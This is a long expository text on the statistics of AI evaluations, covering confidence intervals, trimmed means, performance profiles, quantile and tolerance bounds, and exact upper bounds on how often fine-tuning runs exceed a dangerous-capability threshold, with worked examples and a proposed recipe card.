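For language models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to attach an error bar to an average. The $n$ questions in a test count as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. If question $i$ has the score $s_i$ and the average is $\bar{s}$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

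and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal even if the scores themselves are not. For a claim about only the test's own questions, this interval is too wide, as NIST points out.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage or piece of software. Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, accounts for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one question. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

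Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect with sets of 100 maths problems. When every problem came from a different template, the average had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points over repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%. For a set of programming tasks from a single repository, resampling repositories almost never gave an interval that contained the true value, because there was only one to resample.

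Ten attempts by a single checkpoint have the same defect. Qiu corrects for it by estimating the variation between sources from earlier results and widening the interval to match, which brought coverage on the grouped maths problems back to at least 93%. A developer with one training run could likewise estimate the variation between runs from earlier fine-tuning runs, provided those runs were comparable.

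Asking each question several times removes some of the noise. In an example from Miller, where answers are either right or wrong and difficulty is evenly spread, collecting $K$ answers per question multiplies the variance of the average by $(1+2/K)/3$. Two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller also warns against making a model's answers less random just to get steadier scores. In one case, doing so tripled the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove.

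To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one, so that variation in difficulty largely cancels out. Even then, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions, though the calculation contains an error and the stated assumptions give about 730. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's 60-question test of laboratory knowledge could detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

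### Intervals for small tests

The multiplier of 1.96 is reliable only when $n$ is large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well intervals work with smaller samples. They simulated 200 tests for each combination of 100 known success rates and four test sizes between 3 and 100 questions, 80,000 tests in all, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, supposed 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short.

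The normal formula fails most obviously when a model gets every question wrong. As with the bootstrap, identical scores then produce an interval with no width. For independent right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two simple alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every success rate $\theta$ that satisfies

$$(\hat{\theta}-\theta)^2 \le 1.96^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N},$$

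where $\hat{\theta}$ is the observed rate and $N$ is the number of questions. It judges each possible rate by the amount of noise that this rate would itself produce, so it does not collapse when the observed rate is zero. The other method is Bayesian. It starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and, after $S$ successes, describes what is known about the true rate with a Beta($1+S$, $1+N-S$) distribution. If a model fails all 20 questions in a test, the normal interval runs from 0 to 0, while both alternatives reach up to about 16%.

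For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were also too small in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage. The comparison somewhat favoured this model because the data were simulated from it. When the simulated data did not match its assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

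Bowyer and colleagues do not object to normal intervals for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions. Dangerous-capability tests often have far fewer. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran further simulations for samples of 15 to 100. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 results. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15.

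### Ten runs of one recipe

In the example with ten fine-tuning runs, the scores were 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.83, and the threshold was 0.60. A quarter of ten is two and a half, so the IQM drops the two lowest and two highest scores and gives half weight to 0.41 and 0.46. The result is 0.435, the same as the median.

The mean is 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.13 and a standard error of 0.041. Ten results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval for the mean uses a multiplier of 2.262, from Student's t-distribution, instead of 1.96. The interval is about 0.38 to 0.56. On these figures, the recipe appears to stay below the threshold.

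If the top run had scored a perfect 1.0, the IQM would still be 0.435. The interval for the mean would widen to about 0.36 to 0.62 and would no longer exclude the threshold. A developer using the mean with an interval would therefore have some warning of the dangerous run, but one using the IQM would have none.

The difference grows smaller if more of the top runs score 0.83:

| Runs scoring 0.83 | Mean | IQM | Median |
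|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.47 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.51 | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.435 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.435 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

All three summaries are still below the threshold when four of the ten runs are far above it. The interval for the mean would be a stricter test, since it already includes 0.60 when two runs score 0.83.

However, the t-interval is exact only for normally distributed scores, and the top score here lies almost 13 standard deviations above the average of the other nine. The task also has only ten results, which is below Arawjo's minimum of 15 and too few for the single-task bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues tested.

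Suppose that the recipe produces a score near 0.83 in one run out of ten. About 35% of ten-run tests would then contain no such run. In those tests, the scores would cluster around 0.43 and the t-interval would be roughly 0.41 to 0.45, which is below the true mean of 0.47. The supposed 95% interval would therefore miss the true mean in about a third of tests.

### What trimming removes

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe a real case of this kind, using DQN, a well-known algorithm that learns to play games, in a simple simulated world with puddles to avoid. About 5% of training runs did very badly, and a sample of ten runs would miss all of these about 60% of the time. In one such sample, four of the intervals they tried failed to include the true mean. A more cautious interval did include it, but was so wide that telling DQN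 apart from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs. Missing the failed runs made DQN look better than it was, just as missing the most capable runs in a dangerous-capability test would make a model look safer than it was.

Another problem with the IQM is that it removes rare runs even when they do turn up. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a moon-landing game, some trained agents flew away. In another game, where the agent has to walk past a cliff, a few learned to jump off it immediately. These were real outcomes of training, and Patterson and colleagues object that leaving them out ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. Trimming is also cruder than excluding a trial after reading its transcript, because it removes scores based only on their rank.

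*Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) models a measurement that, with probability $q$, gives an ordinary value $\phi$ plus some noise, and otherwise fails and gives the value $V$. The mean estimates $q\phi+(1-q)V$, while the median estimates $\phi$. If $V$ is the output of a failed calculation, $\phi$ is the right target and the median is the better summary. But if $V$ is the score of a checkpoint that can help someone build a weapon, a developer who uses the median ignores the result the test was meant to detect. More runs will not help, because they only make the median a more precise estimate of $\phi$.

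Patterson and colleagues also give the reply to their objection. They say the researchers who proposed the IQM meant it for pooling results across many environments. Some Atari games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and either kind can distort an average over the whole set. This is a fair defence of using the IQM to rank algorithms, but it does not apply well to rule-out evaluations. A single task leaves nothing to pool, and when there are several, the tasks on which a model does best are usually the ones that matter. A model that always succeeds at two out of ten attack tasks and always fails the other eight has an IQM of zero.

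A developer can report a trimmed mean without hiding extreme results. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, uses a mean with 10% trimmed from each end as its headline figure, because a few absurd forecasts had pushed one model's plain mean error to around $10^{54}$. It also reports the share of very large errors. It does not use the median because the median hid an increase in large errors that was one of the study's main findings. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer could likewise report a trimmed mean together with the number of runs above the threshold.

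Trimming only the low scores would be easier to defend. Bugs and refusals usually lower a score, so the lowest results are the most likely to understate what a model can do. In the ten-run example, dropping the two lowest scores would raise the mean from 0.47 to 0.49.

### What a low centre establishes

If the true median of a recipe's scores is below the threshold, at least half of its training runs will fall below it. A low mean gives a weaker guarantee. Scores in the example cannot be negative, so if the true mean is 0.47, at most 78% of runs can reach 0.60, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.47. For a true IQM of 0.435, the limit is about 61%. These are worst cases, but a central summary alone supports no tighter limit. A recipe that exceeded the threshold in 40% of runs could have any of the three figures.

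To say more, a developer has to assume something about the spread and shape of the scores. If all runs followed a normal distribution like that of the nine lower ones, a score of 0.60 would be more than five standard deviations above the centre and would almost never occur. The developer can't reasonably assume this after seeing the tenth run, but might well have done so after only nine.

A low central score is good evidence that a capability is not typical of a training recipe, and that someone who trains a model once with that recipe is more likely than not to end up without it. Central scores are also useful for comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe, because evaluators can usually detect a general improvement in fewer runs with an average than with a maximum. However, two models with the same average can still differ in how often they produce very high scores.

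Unlike trimmed summaries, the plain mean also gives the expected number of successes when many people make one attempt each. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about 100 successes, but the interquartile mean of those results would be zero.

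## The case for publishing the full distribution

A mean and standard deviation do not show how often a training recipe produces very high scores. The ten fine-tuning runs in the running example have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and one of them scored 0.83, far above the threshold of 0.60. Another recipe could score 0.35 in five runs and 0.59 in the other five. Its mean and standard deviation would be the same to two decimal places, but none of its runs would reach the threshold. Readers who had the individual scores could easily tell the two recipes apart.

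Readers may also disagree about the threshold. Someone who thinks 0.45 is already dangerous on this test will find three such runs in the original example and five in the other recipe, and so will worry more about the recipe that looked safer at 0.60. They couldn't work out either count from the mean. The main argument for publishing every result is that readers can calculate any summary from the scores, which they couldn't recover if only a summary were published.

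Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a simple driving simulation. The mean score was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a minority of runs did much better, reaching about −250. A developer who reported only the mean for a dangerous-capability test with similar results would slightly overstate the typical run and greatly understate the most capable ones.

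### Reading a performance profile

The empirical distribution function gives, for each possible score, the share of runs that scored at or below it. A performance profile turns this round and gives the share of runs above each score. For $N$ runs on one task, with scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its height at a score $\tau$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_n>\tau],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the run scored above $\tau$ and 0 if it did not. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting this curve alongside the interquartile mean.

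The plot for the ten-run example has the score on the horizontal axis and the share of runs that scored higher on the vertical axis. The line stays at a height of 1 until 0.38, the lowest score. Between 0.38 and 0.48 it drops steeply in nine steps of 0.1. It then stays flat at 0.1 until 0.83, where it falls to zero. The long flat stretch comes from the one run that differs from the rest. At the threshold of 0.60 the height is 0.1, so one run in ten scored higher. The line passes a height of one half at the median, and the area under it is the mean.

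An outlier stays visible in this profile without distorting the rest of it, because a single run can change the profile's height by at most 0.1. If the top run had scored 1.0, the flat section would be longer but no higher, and the value at 0.60 would be the same.

Profiles also show when the choice of threshold matters. If one recipe's curve is above another's at every score, the first recipe has more runs above any threshold. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. Agarwal and colleagues found that it is rare on benchmarks with many tasks, where the curves often cross several times. On Atari games, for example, the algorithm IQN appeared better than Rainbow at scores of at least twice the human level, and worse below that.

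Their version pools the scores from all tasks, which would be risky in a rule-out evaluation. Suppose that ten training runs each attempt ten tasks, and ten of the 100 scores are above the threshold. One run may have succeeded at all ten tasks, or every run may have succeeded at the same task. The pooled profile has a height of 0.1 at the threshold in both cases, but the danger is confined to a rare checkpoint only in the first. A hundred attempts by a single checkpoint could also produce the same curve. To be useful, published scores need labels for the task, the training run and the attempt.

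### A hundred runs on each task

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed. They scored each run by its average reward over the whole of training. Some of the resulting distributions were roughly normal, some were skewed and some had two peaks. Only about 32% of the distributions showed no significant departure from normal in a standard test.

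The clearest failure of a conventional summary came from PPO on the task of swinging a pendulum upright. About 30% of the runs failed and scored close to zero. Researchers often report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, but here that range excluded the failed runs.

This happens whenever scores form two tight clusters of unequal size. If the clusters are a distance $d$ apart and the smaller one holds a share $p$ of the runs, the smaller cluster is $(1-p)d$ from the mean. That is more than one standard deviation, $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, because $p$ is below one half. In a dangerous-capability test, the smaller cluster could be the highly capable runs. If three of the ten runs in the example had scored 0.83, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation would be 0.34 to 0.74. That range leaves out all three of those runs, and its upper part covers scores that no run achieved.

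Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting an inter-percentile range instead. Theirs runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, as a share of the range of scores on the task:

$$\frac{Q(0.95)-Q(0.05)}{M-m},$$

where $Q(u)$ is again the score below which a share $u$ of the runs falls, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest scores for the task. They chose the middle 90% as a compromise, wide enough to indicate risk but not so wide that one freak run determines the result. On the 21 tasks they used for comparing algorithms, this range averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four they compared. In their experiments with supervised learning, such as image classification, it never exceeded 5%. The large spreads are therefore no guide to how much fine-tuned language models vary.

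The inter-percentile range has two drawbacks for a rule-out evaluation. It measures how wide the distribution is but not where it lies, so a recipe far below the threshold and one far above it can have the same value. It also ignores the top 5% of runs. Publishing the percentiles themselves would fix the first problem and make comparisons more informative. Averaged over five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49% of the scale and DQN's 95th percentile was 28%. Rainbow's near-worst runs thus tended to beat DQN's near-best runs, which is a much stronger result than a difference between means.

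With few runs, extreme percentiles depend on arbitrary conventions for calculating them. The 95th percentile of the ten-run example is 0.67 if the software interpolates between the top two scores in the usual way, and 0.83 if it takes the nearest score. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their measure needs enough runs to be accurate and is less suited to large language models, where each run is expensive. They prefer it to performance profiles partly because a separate profile for every algorithm and task would have required more than 100 plots. A developer with a handful of tests for each capability threshold would need few plots and can publish the profiles.

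### What ten runs can support

A published distribution is still only a sample, and the next ten runs would give a different one. Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, show how to put confidence intervals around its quantiles without assuming that the scores are normal. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and write $X_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th lowest. Each independent run has a probability $u$ of falling below the true quantile $Q(u)$, so the number of runs below it follows a binomial distribution. For continuous scores,

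$$P\big(X_{(k)}\le Q(u)\le X_{(l)}\big)=\sum_{s=k}^{l-1}\binom{n}{s}u^s(1-u)^{n-s}.$$

With ten runs, the range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest is a 97.9% confidence interval for the median. In the example it runs from 0.40 to 0.48, so the developer has good evidence that at least half of all runs with this recipe would score below the 0.60 threshold. Higher quantiles are much less certain. The best available interval for the 75th percentile has about 92% confidence and runs from 0.43 to 0.83, with the threshold well inside it.

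No choice of scores gives a 95% interval for the 75th percentile from ten runs. Lehmann and Paromau calculate the smallest number of runs that makes such an interval possible:

| Quantile | Runs needed for a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Median | 6 |
| 75th percentile | 11 |
| 90th percentile | 29 |
| 95th percentile | 59 |
| 99th percentile | 299 |

They also tested the intervals on real training runs. In 42 experiments on two image-recognition tasks and one materials science task, they trained each model 500 to 1,000 times, then drew small samples of those runs to see how often the intervals contained the right value. With ten runs, only the intervals for the middle quantiles were reliable. They conclude that 15 to 25 runs are enough for quantiles up to about the 90th percentile. That is slightly optimistic, because by their own calculation even a 90% interval for the 90th percentile needs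 22 runs.

The extra runs can reveal differences that don't show up in the mean. In one comparison, average accuracy was 0.874 when the random search for training settings varied and 0.872 when the random alterations to the training images varied. The intervals for the 10th percentile were 0.870 to 0.873 and 0.860 to 0.868, so the unlucky runs were clearly worse when the image alterations varied. In a dangerous-capability test, the percentile to compare would be the 90th.

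When a developer wants to make a claim about most individual runs, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which covers a chosen share of all possible runs with a chosen confidence. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval approaches the true spread of the runs, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width.

In a rule-out evaluation only the upper limit matters, and the simplest one is the highest score observed. That score falls below the true 95th percentile only if all $n$ runs do, which has probability $0.95^n$. The highest score is therefore an upper bound on that percentile with confidence $1-0.95^n$, which first exceeds 95% at 59 runs. With ten runs, the confidence is only 40%. At 95% confidence, the highest of ten runs is an upper bound only for percentiles up to about the 74th.

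Nuclear engineers have used this rule, known as Wilks' formula, since the 1990s. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) explain in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* why they avoid the more convenient assumption of a normal distribution. They simulated contamination readings from a skewed distribution in which 5% of values exceeded a safety limit. In 5,000 samples of ten readings each, the normal approximation underestimated that 5% risk 68% of the time. With 30 readings per sample, it did so 71% of the time, so more data did not help. Wilks' formula can also underestimate the risk when the sample is small, but it gives the probability of that happening.

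Pál and Makai point out in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the whole procedure may well produce a higher tolerance limit, so the limit is not a ceiling, though it is easily mistaken for one. If the limit is the highest score from 59 runs, another 59 runs have a one-half chance of beating it, because the top score of all 118 is equally likely to be in either batch. A developer who repeated the procedure and published only the lower limit would overstate the evidence.

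These intervals are valid for a quantile chosen in advance. If readers are free to pick any threshold after seeing the scores, they need a band that covers the whole distribution at once. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, build one from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With a confidence of $1-\delta$, the true distribution function is everywhere within

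$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed one, for any shape of distribution, provided that the runs are independent. The same band gives simultaneous limits for every quantile and, if scores have a known minimum and maximum, for the mean.

For ten runs and 95% confidence, $\Delta$ is 0.43. The observed share of runs above 0.60 is 0.1, so the true share could be from 0 to 0.53. The median could be as high as 0.83, although the upper limit of the interval for the median was 0.48. The limits for the mean are about 0.23 and 0.73. Narrowing the band to 0.10 on each side would take 185 runs, and narrowing it to 0.05 would take 738.

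Much of this width comes from covering every threshold at once. If 59 runs all scored below 0.60, the tolerance limit would support a claim that at least 95% of runs score below 0.60, while the band would still allow up to 18% to score at or above it. An exact bound on the exceedance rate is better for a single threshold chosen in advance. The band is most useful as a check on readers or developers who choose their threshold after seeing the results.

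### Who makes the safety claim

A developer could publish every score and still not say whether the model is safe. The reader would have to choose a threshold, decide how many runs above it are acceptable and judge whether the evidence is strong enough. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers already publish results without explaining why those results indicate safety. A longer list of scores would not supply that explanation, and outside readers usually know less than the developer about what a score means in practice.

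The objection is a good reason for developers to state their claim and explain their reasoning, but not to withhold the scores. Suppose the developer in the ten-run example reports an interquartile mean of 0.435 and concludes that the recipe is below the threshold. If the scores are published too, a reader can see that one run scored 0.83 and ask why it does not count. Otherwise, the reader has to accept or reject the conclusion without being able to check it.

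Researchers have already done this kind of checking in reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues obtained and reanalysed the individual runs behind several published algorithms for controlling simulated robots. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were supposed to have improved on. Agarwal and colleagues also released all their own runs and urged other researchers to do the same so that later analysts could reuse them.

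Several groups want AI evaluations in general to report more than an overall score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should also publish the result for each question, because faulty questions and leaked answers are nearly impossible to detect from a total. The project behind it has collected 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common file format that links summary scores to the underlying prompts, outputs and individual results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that fuller reports on chemical and biological tests would let more experts find weaknesses in the methods.

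Some of this material is too dangerous to publish. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, high-level findings and results on public benchmarks can go to everyone, while detailed results go only to trusted networks and specific vulnerabilities stay private. Those limits make sense for prompts and answers about pathogens, but a list of ten scores labelled by training run contains no biological information, so in most cases a developer could publish it safely. The exception is a model whose weights are public, because an attacker could use the share of fine-tuning runs above the threshold to estimate how many to try.

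## The case for bounding the rate of rare outcomes

Publishing every score lets readers do their own calculations, but someone still has to decide what the scores prove. A company that plans to release a model's weights may want to claim that people who fine-tune it will rarely end up with a dangerous model. That is a claim about how often a training run scores above the threshold. The direct way to support it is to count the runs that do and calculate an upper bound, which is the highest rate that could plausibly have produced so low a count.

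Statisticians have long bounded the rate of rare outcomes in studies of drug side effects and reactor safety. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, do the same for fine-tuned language models. They argue that anyone who publishes a training recipe should report how often its runs fail, and they use more than 2,000 training runs to show that the usual summaries are a poor substitute for that rate.

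### What a clean record proves

Let $p$ be the exceedance rate, the probability that a new training run scores above the threshold. If runs are independent, the probability that $n$ runs all stay below the threshold is $(1-p)^n$. At a true rate of 30%, ten runs would all stay below the threshold only about 3% of the time, compared with about 35% of the time at a rate of 10%. Ten clean runs are therefore good evidence against a rate of 30% but very weak evidence against a rate of 10%.

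The upper confidence bound, $p_U$, is the rate at which a clean record would have only a small chance, $\delta$, of occurring:

$$(1-p_U)^n=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. Ten clean runs then give a bound of 26%, and 59 clean runs give one just under 5%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials and use it to plan them. Up to 31% of patients given initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin can expect permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the second drug is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no side effects appeared in a small trial.

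When $n$ is large, $1-\delta^{1/n}$ is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, so the bound is about $3/n$, which is easy to work out in one's head. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 5.1% for 59 clean runs and 30% for ten. The approximation is always slightly too high, and more so when there are few runs.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators also use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, which can overstate the true frequency. This happens because $3/n$ is an upper limit, and a small trial makes it large however rare the side effect is. Similarly, ten clean training runs are too few to rule out that a quarter of all runs are dangerous,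 but they don't suggest that a quarter are.

A developer can also solve the formula for $n$ to find out how many clean runs a claim would need. For a highest tolerable rate $\varepsilon$, the answer is $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up:

| Highest tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 runs | 29 runs | 44 runs |
| 5% | 45 runs | 59 runs | 90 runs |
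| 1% | 230 runs | 299 runs | 459 runs |

Choi and colleagues set the tolerance and the chance of error to the same value, which gives 22, 59 or 459 runs depending on that value. Nuclear engineers also get 59 from Wilks' formula. The reasoning is the same because a record is clean exactly when its highest score is below the threshold.

### When some runs exceed the threshold

Clopper and Pearson extended the idea to records that are not clean in 1934. If $k$ of the $n$ runs exceeded the threshold, the bound is the rate at which $k$ or fewer exceedances would have a probability of $\delta$:

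$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $j$ exceedances. With $k=0$, only the first term is left, and the equation reduces to the one for a clean record.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because it uses these probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a normal distribution. For any number of runs and any true rate, the bound is at or above the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. The Wilson interval's coverage is about right on average but can be too low for particular rates. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement-learning programs, uses Clopper-Pearson because normal approximations are least accurate near 0% and 100%, where safety claims usually lie. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and have the same probability of failure.

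A cautious upper bound can be surprisingly close to the true rate. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) simulated samples of 200 trials with a true error rate of 10%. The average upper bound was 14.3% for Clopper-Pearson, 15.6% for a newer method based on betting and 18.7% for Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score with a fixed range.

In the ten-run example, one score (0.83) is above the threshold of 0.60. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous runs is about 39% and the corresponding lower bound is 0.5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from one run in 200 to nearly two in five. If the developer had stopped after the nine lower scores, the upper bound would have been about 28%. At a tolerance of 10%, the developer would have to withhold approval in either case. This is the main attraction of the bound, because those nine runs pass under all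 the other summaries.

### Mean plus two standard deviations

Engineers often protect against extreme results by adding two standard deviations to the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about 2.3% of runs score above that sum. The nine lower scores have a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.031, so the sum is 0.49 and the recipe passes comfortably. With the tenth run included, the sum rises to 0.73 and the recipe fails. The rule therefore fails the recipe only after the developer has seen a dangerous run. Until then, the other scores are so similar that the standard deviation is small and the recipe looks very safe.

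A larger multiplier would not have helped. The k-factor method, which Blatman and colleagues tested on simulated contamination readings, raises the multiplier to allow for a small sample. For nine runs, the multiplier needed to cover 95% of runs with 95% confidence is about 3.03. This moves the line to 0.52, and the recipe still passes. On the skewed data in their simulations, the method underestimated the risk in 17% of samples of ten readings and 25% of samples of thirty, so it became less reliable with more data.

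Nor does it help much to drop the assumption of a normal distribution while keeping the mean and standard deviation. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, the share of runs that are $t$ or more above the mean is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+t^2/\sigma^2},$$

whatever the shape of the distribution, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. At two standard deviations the limit is 20%, so even with a perfectly known mean and standard deviation the rule guarantees much less than 2.3%. In practice the developer has to estimate both. Using the nine scores, the inequality puts the share of runs at or above 0.60 at no more than about 3%, although the recipe's next run scored 0.83. Blatman and colleagues make their estimates more cautious with a bootstrap, but no resampling of nine scores between 0.38 and 0.48 can produce a score of 0.83.

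### Thirty-six recipes, 59 runs each

Choi and colleagues first checked what developers report about the fine-tuned language models they share on Hugging Face, the main website for open models. Each model there normally comes with a model card, a page that describes it. In October 2026, they took the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned models and examined the cards of the top 100 and of 200 others drawn at random. In the random group, 65% of cards listed the training settings and 56% even gave the random seed, but only three cards reported results from more than one training run. None of the 300 models had a card with a failure rate. Two cards disclosed that the released model was the best of three seeds, and another mentioned a discarded run that had collapsed to the level of guessing. (Frontier developers' system cards have the same gap.)

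They then measured failure rates themselves. The task was to detect made-up answers to questions in the HaluEval-QA dataset. They combined nine base models, from 110 million to almost 15 billion parameters, with four amounts of training data to make 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times with new seeds, for 2,124 runs. The score was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true answers and on made-up ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. A run failed if it scored below 0.70, and a recipe was acceptable if no more than 10% of its runs failed.

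One recipe for training RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, used 2,000 examples. Most of the 59 runs scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below 0.70, several of them close to chance. The mean was 0.884, a score that almost no run had. The exact upper bound on the failure rate, at 90% confidence, was 28.6%.

Choi and colleagues compared six rules for approving a recipe, applying each rule to each recipe's first five runs and to all 59. They also split each recipe's runs at random 1,000 times, using 29 runs for the decision and checking how often the other 30 failed.

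| Approve the recipe if | Approved from 5 runs | Approved from 59 runs | Approved from 59, but over 10% had failed | Approvals with over 10% failures in held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| Lower bootstrap limit for the mean is at least 0.70 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
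| Observed failure rate is at most 10% | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Exact upper bound is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

The mean rule approved 27 recipes, and 15 of them failed in more than one run in ten. Extra runs did not help. The exact bound rejected all 15 and approved nine of the other 12. The remaining three each failed in three to five of 59 runs, too close to the tolerance to settle.

The two-standard-deviation rule, which subtracts here because a low score is the failure, did fairly well with 59 runs. It approved two more recipes than the exact bound did, and none of the recipes it approved had an observed failure rate over 10%. But it approved more recipes with five runs than with 59, because a sample of five often contains no collapsed run. The observed failure rate has the same weakness, since it is zero when none of the five runs fails.

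The 48% and the 0.6% are specific to this collection of recipes. If all 36 had been reliable, the mean rule would have made few mistakes. The held-out figures are also noisy, since a recipe with an acceptable true failure rate of 8% would still show a failure rate above 10% in about 22% of held-out samples. The stronger argument for the exact bound is its guarantee, which does not depend on the mix of recipes. At the settings Choi and colleagues used, any recipe whose true failure rate is above the tolerance has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly approved.

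### Fixing the rule before the first run

That guarantee holds only if the developer does not adjust the test after seeing the results. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a recipe card, an addition to the model card that follows a fixed protocol. Before the first run, the developer chooses the required score, the tolerance, the chance of error and the number of runs. It then trains the model with a new seed for each run, without selecting runs or stopping them early based on their scores on the evaluation data. Every run counts, including any that the developer would normally throw away. The claim is "established" if the upper bound is within the tolerance and "not established" otherwise. The card also lists the score of every run, who chose the tolerance, who accepted the risk and what happens if the claim is not established.

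Fixing the number of runs in advance matters because adding runs after a failed test gives an unreliable recipe more chances to pass. At a tolerance of 10% and 90% confidence, a recipe passes with no failures in 22 runs, at most one in 38 or at most two in 52. If a recipe's true failure rate is just over 10%, each of these tests alone would pass it slightly less than 10% of the time, but a developer who tried the three in turn, adding runs each time the recipe did not pass, would pass it about 17% of the time. Choi and colleagues allow extra runs, but the developer has to plan for them by dividing the permitted chance of error between the verdicts, and the new card has to report the old one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) instead uses an anytime-valid bound, which remains correct whenever the tester stops but is usually wider than a bound for a fixed number of runs.

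The protocol cannot force a developer to be honest, and Choi and colleagues concede that no outsider can confirm that a developer counted every past run. An auditor with the recipe and the data could still catch a badly wrong card with a few new runs, because a failure rate far above the bound would be strong evidence against the card.

### New data and new settings

A bound applies only to the recipe that the developer tested. Choi and colleagues adapted four of their recipes to two related tasks, detecting made-up statements in dialogues and in summaries. BERT-base, the smallest model, had no failures in 59 runs on the original task, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and 5 of 29 on summaries. None of the eight adapted recipes passed, and the lowest failure rate among them was 17%. The new data may not be the only reason for the failures, because the adapted runs also trained for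 75 steps instead of 120.

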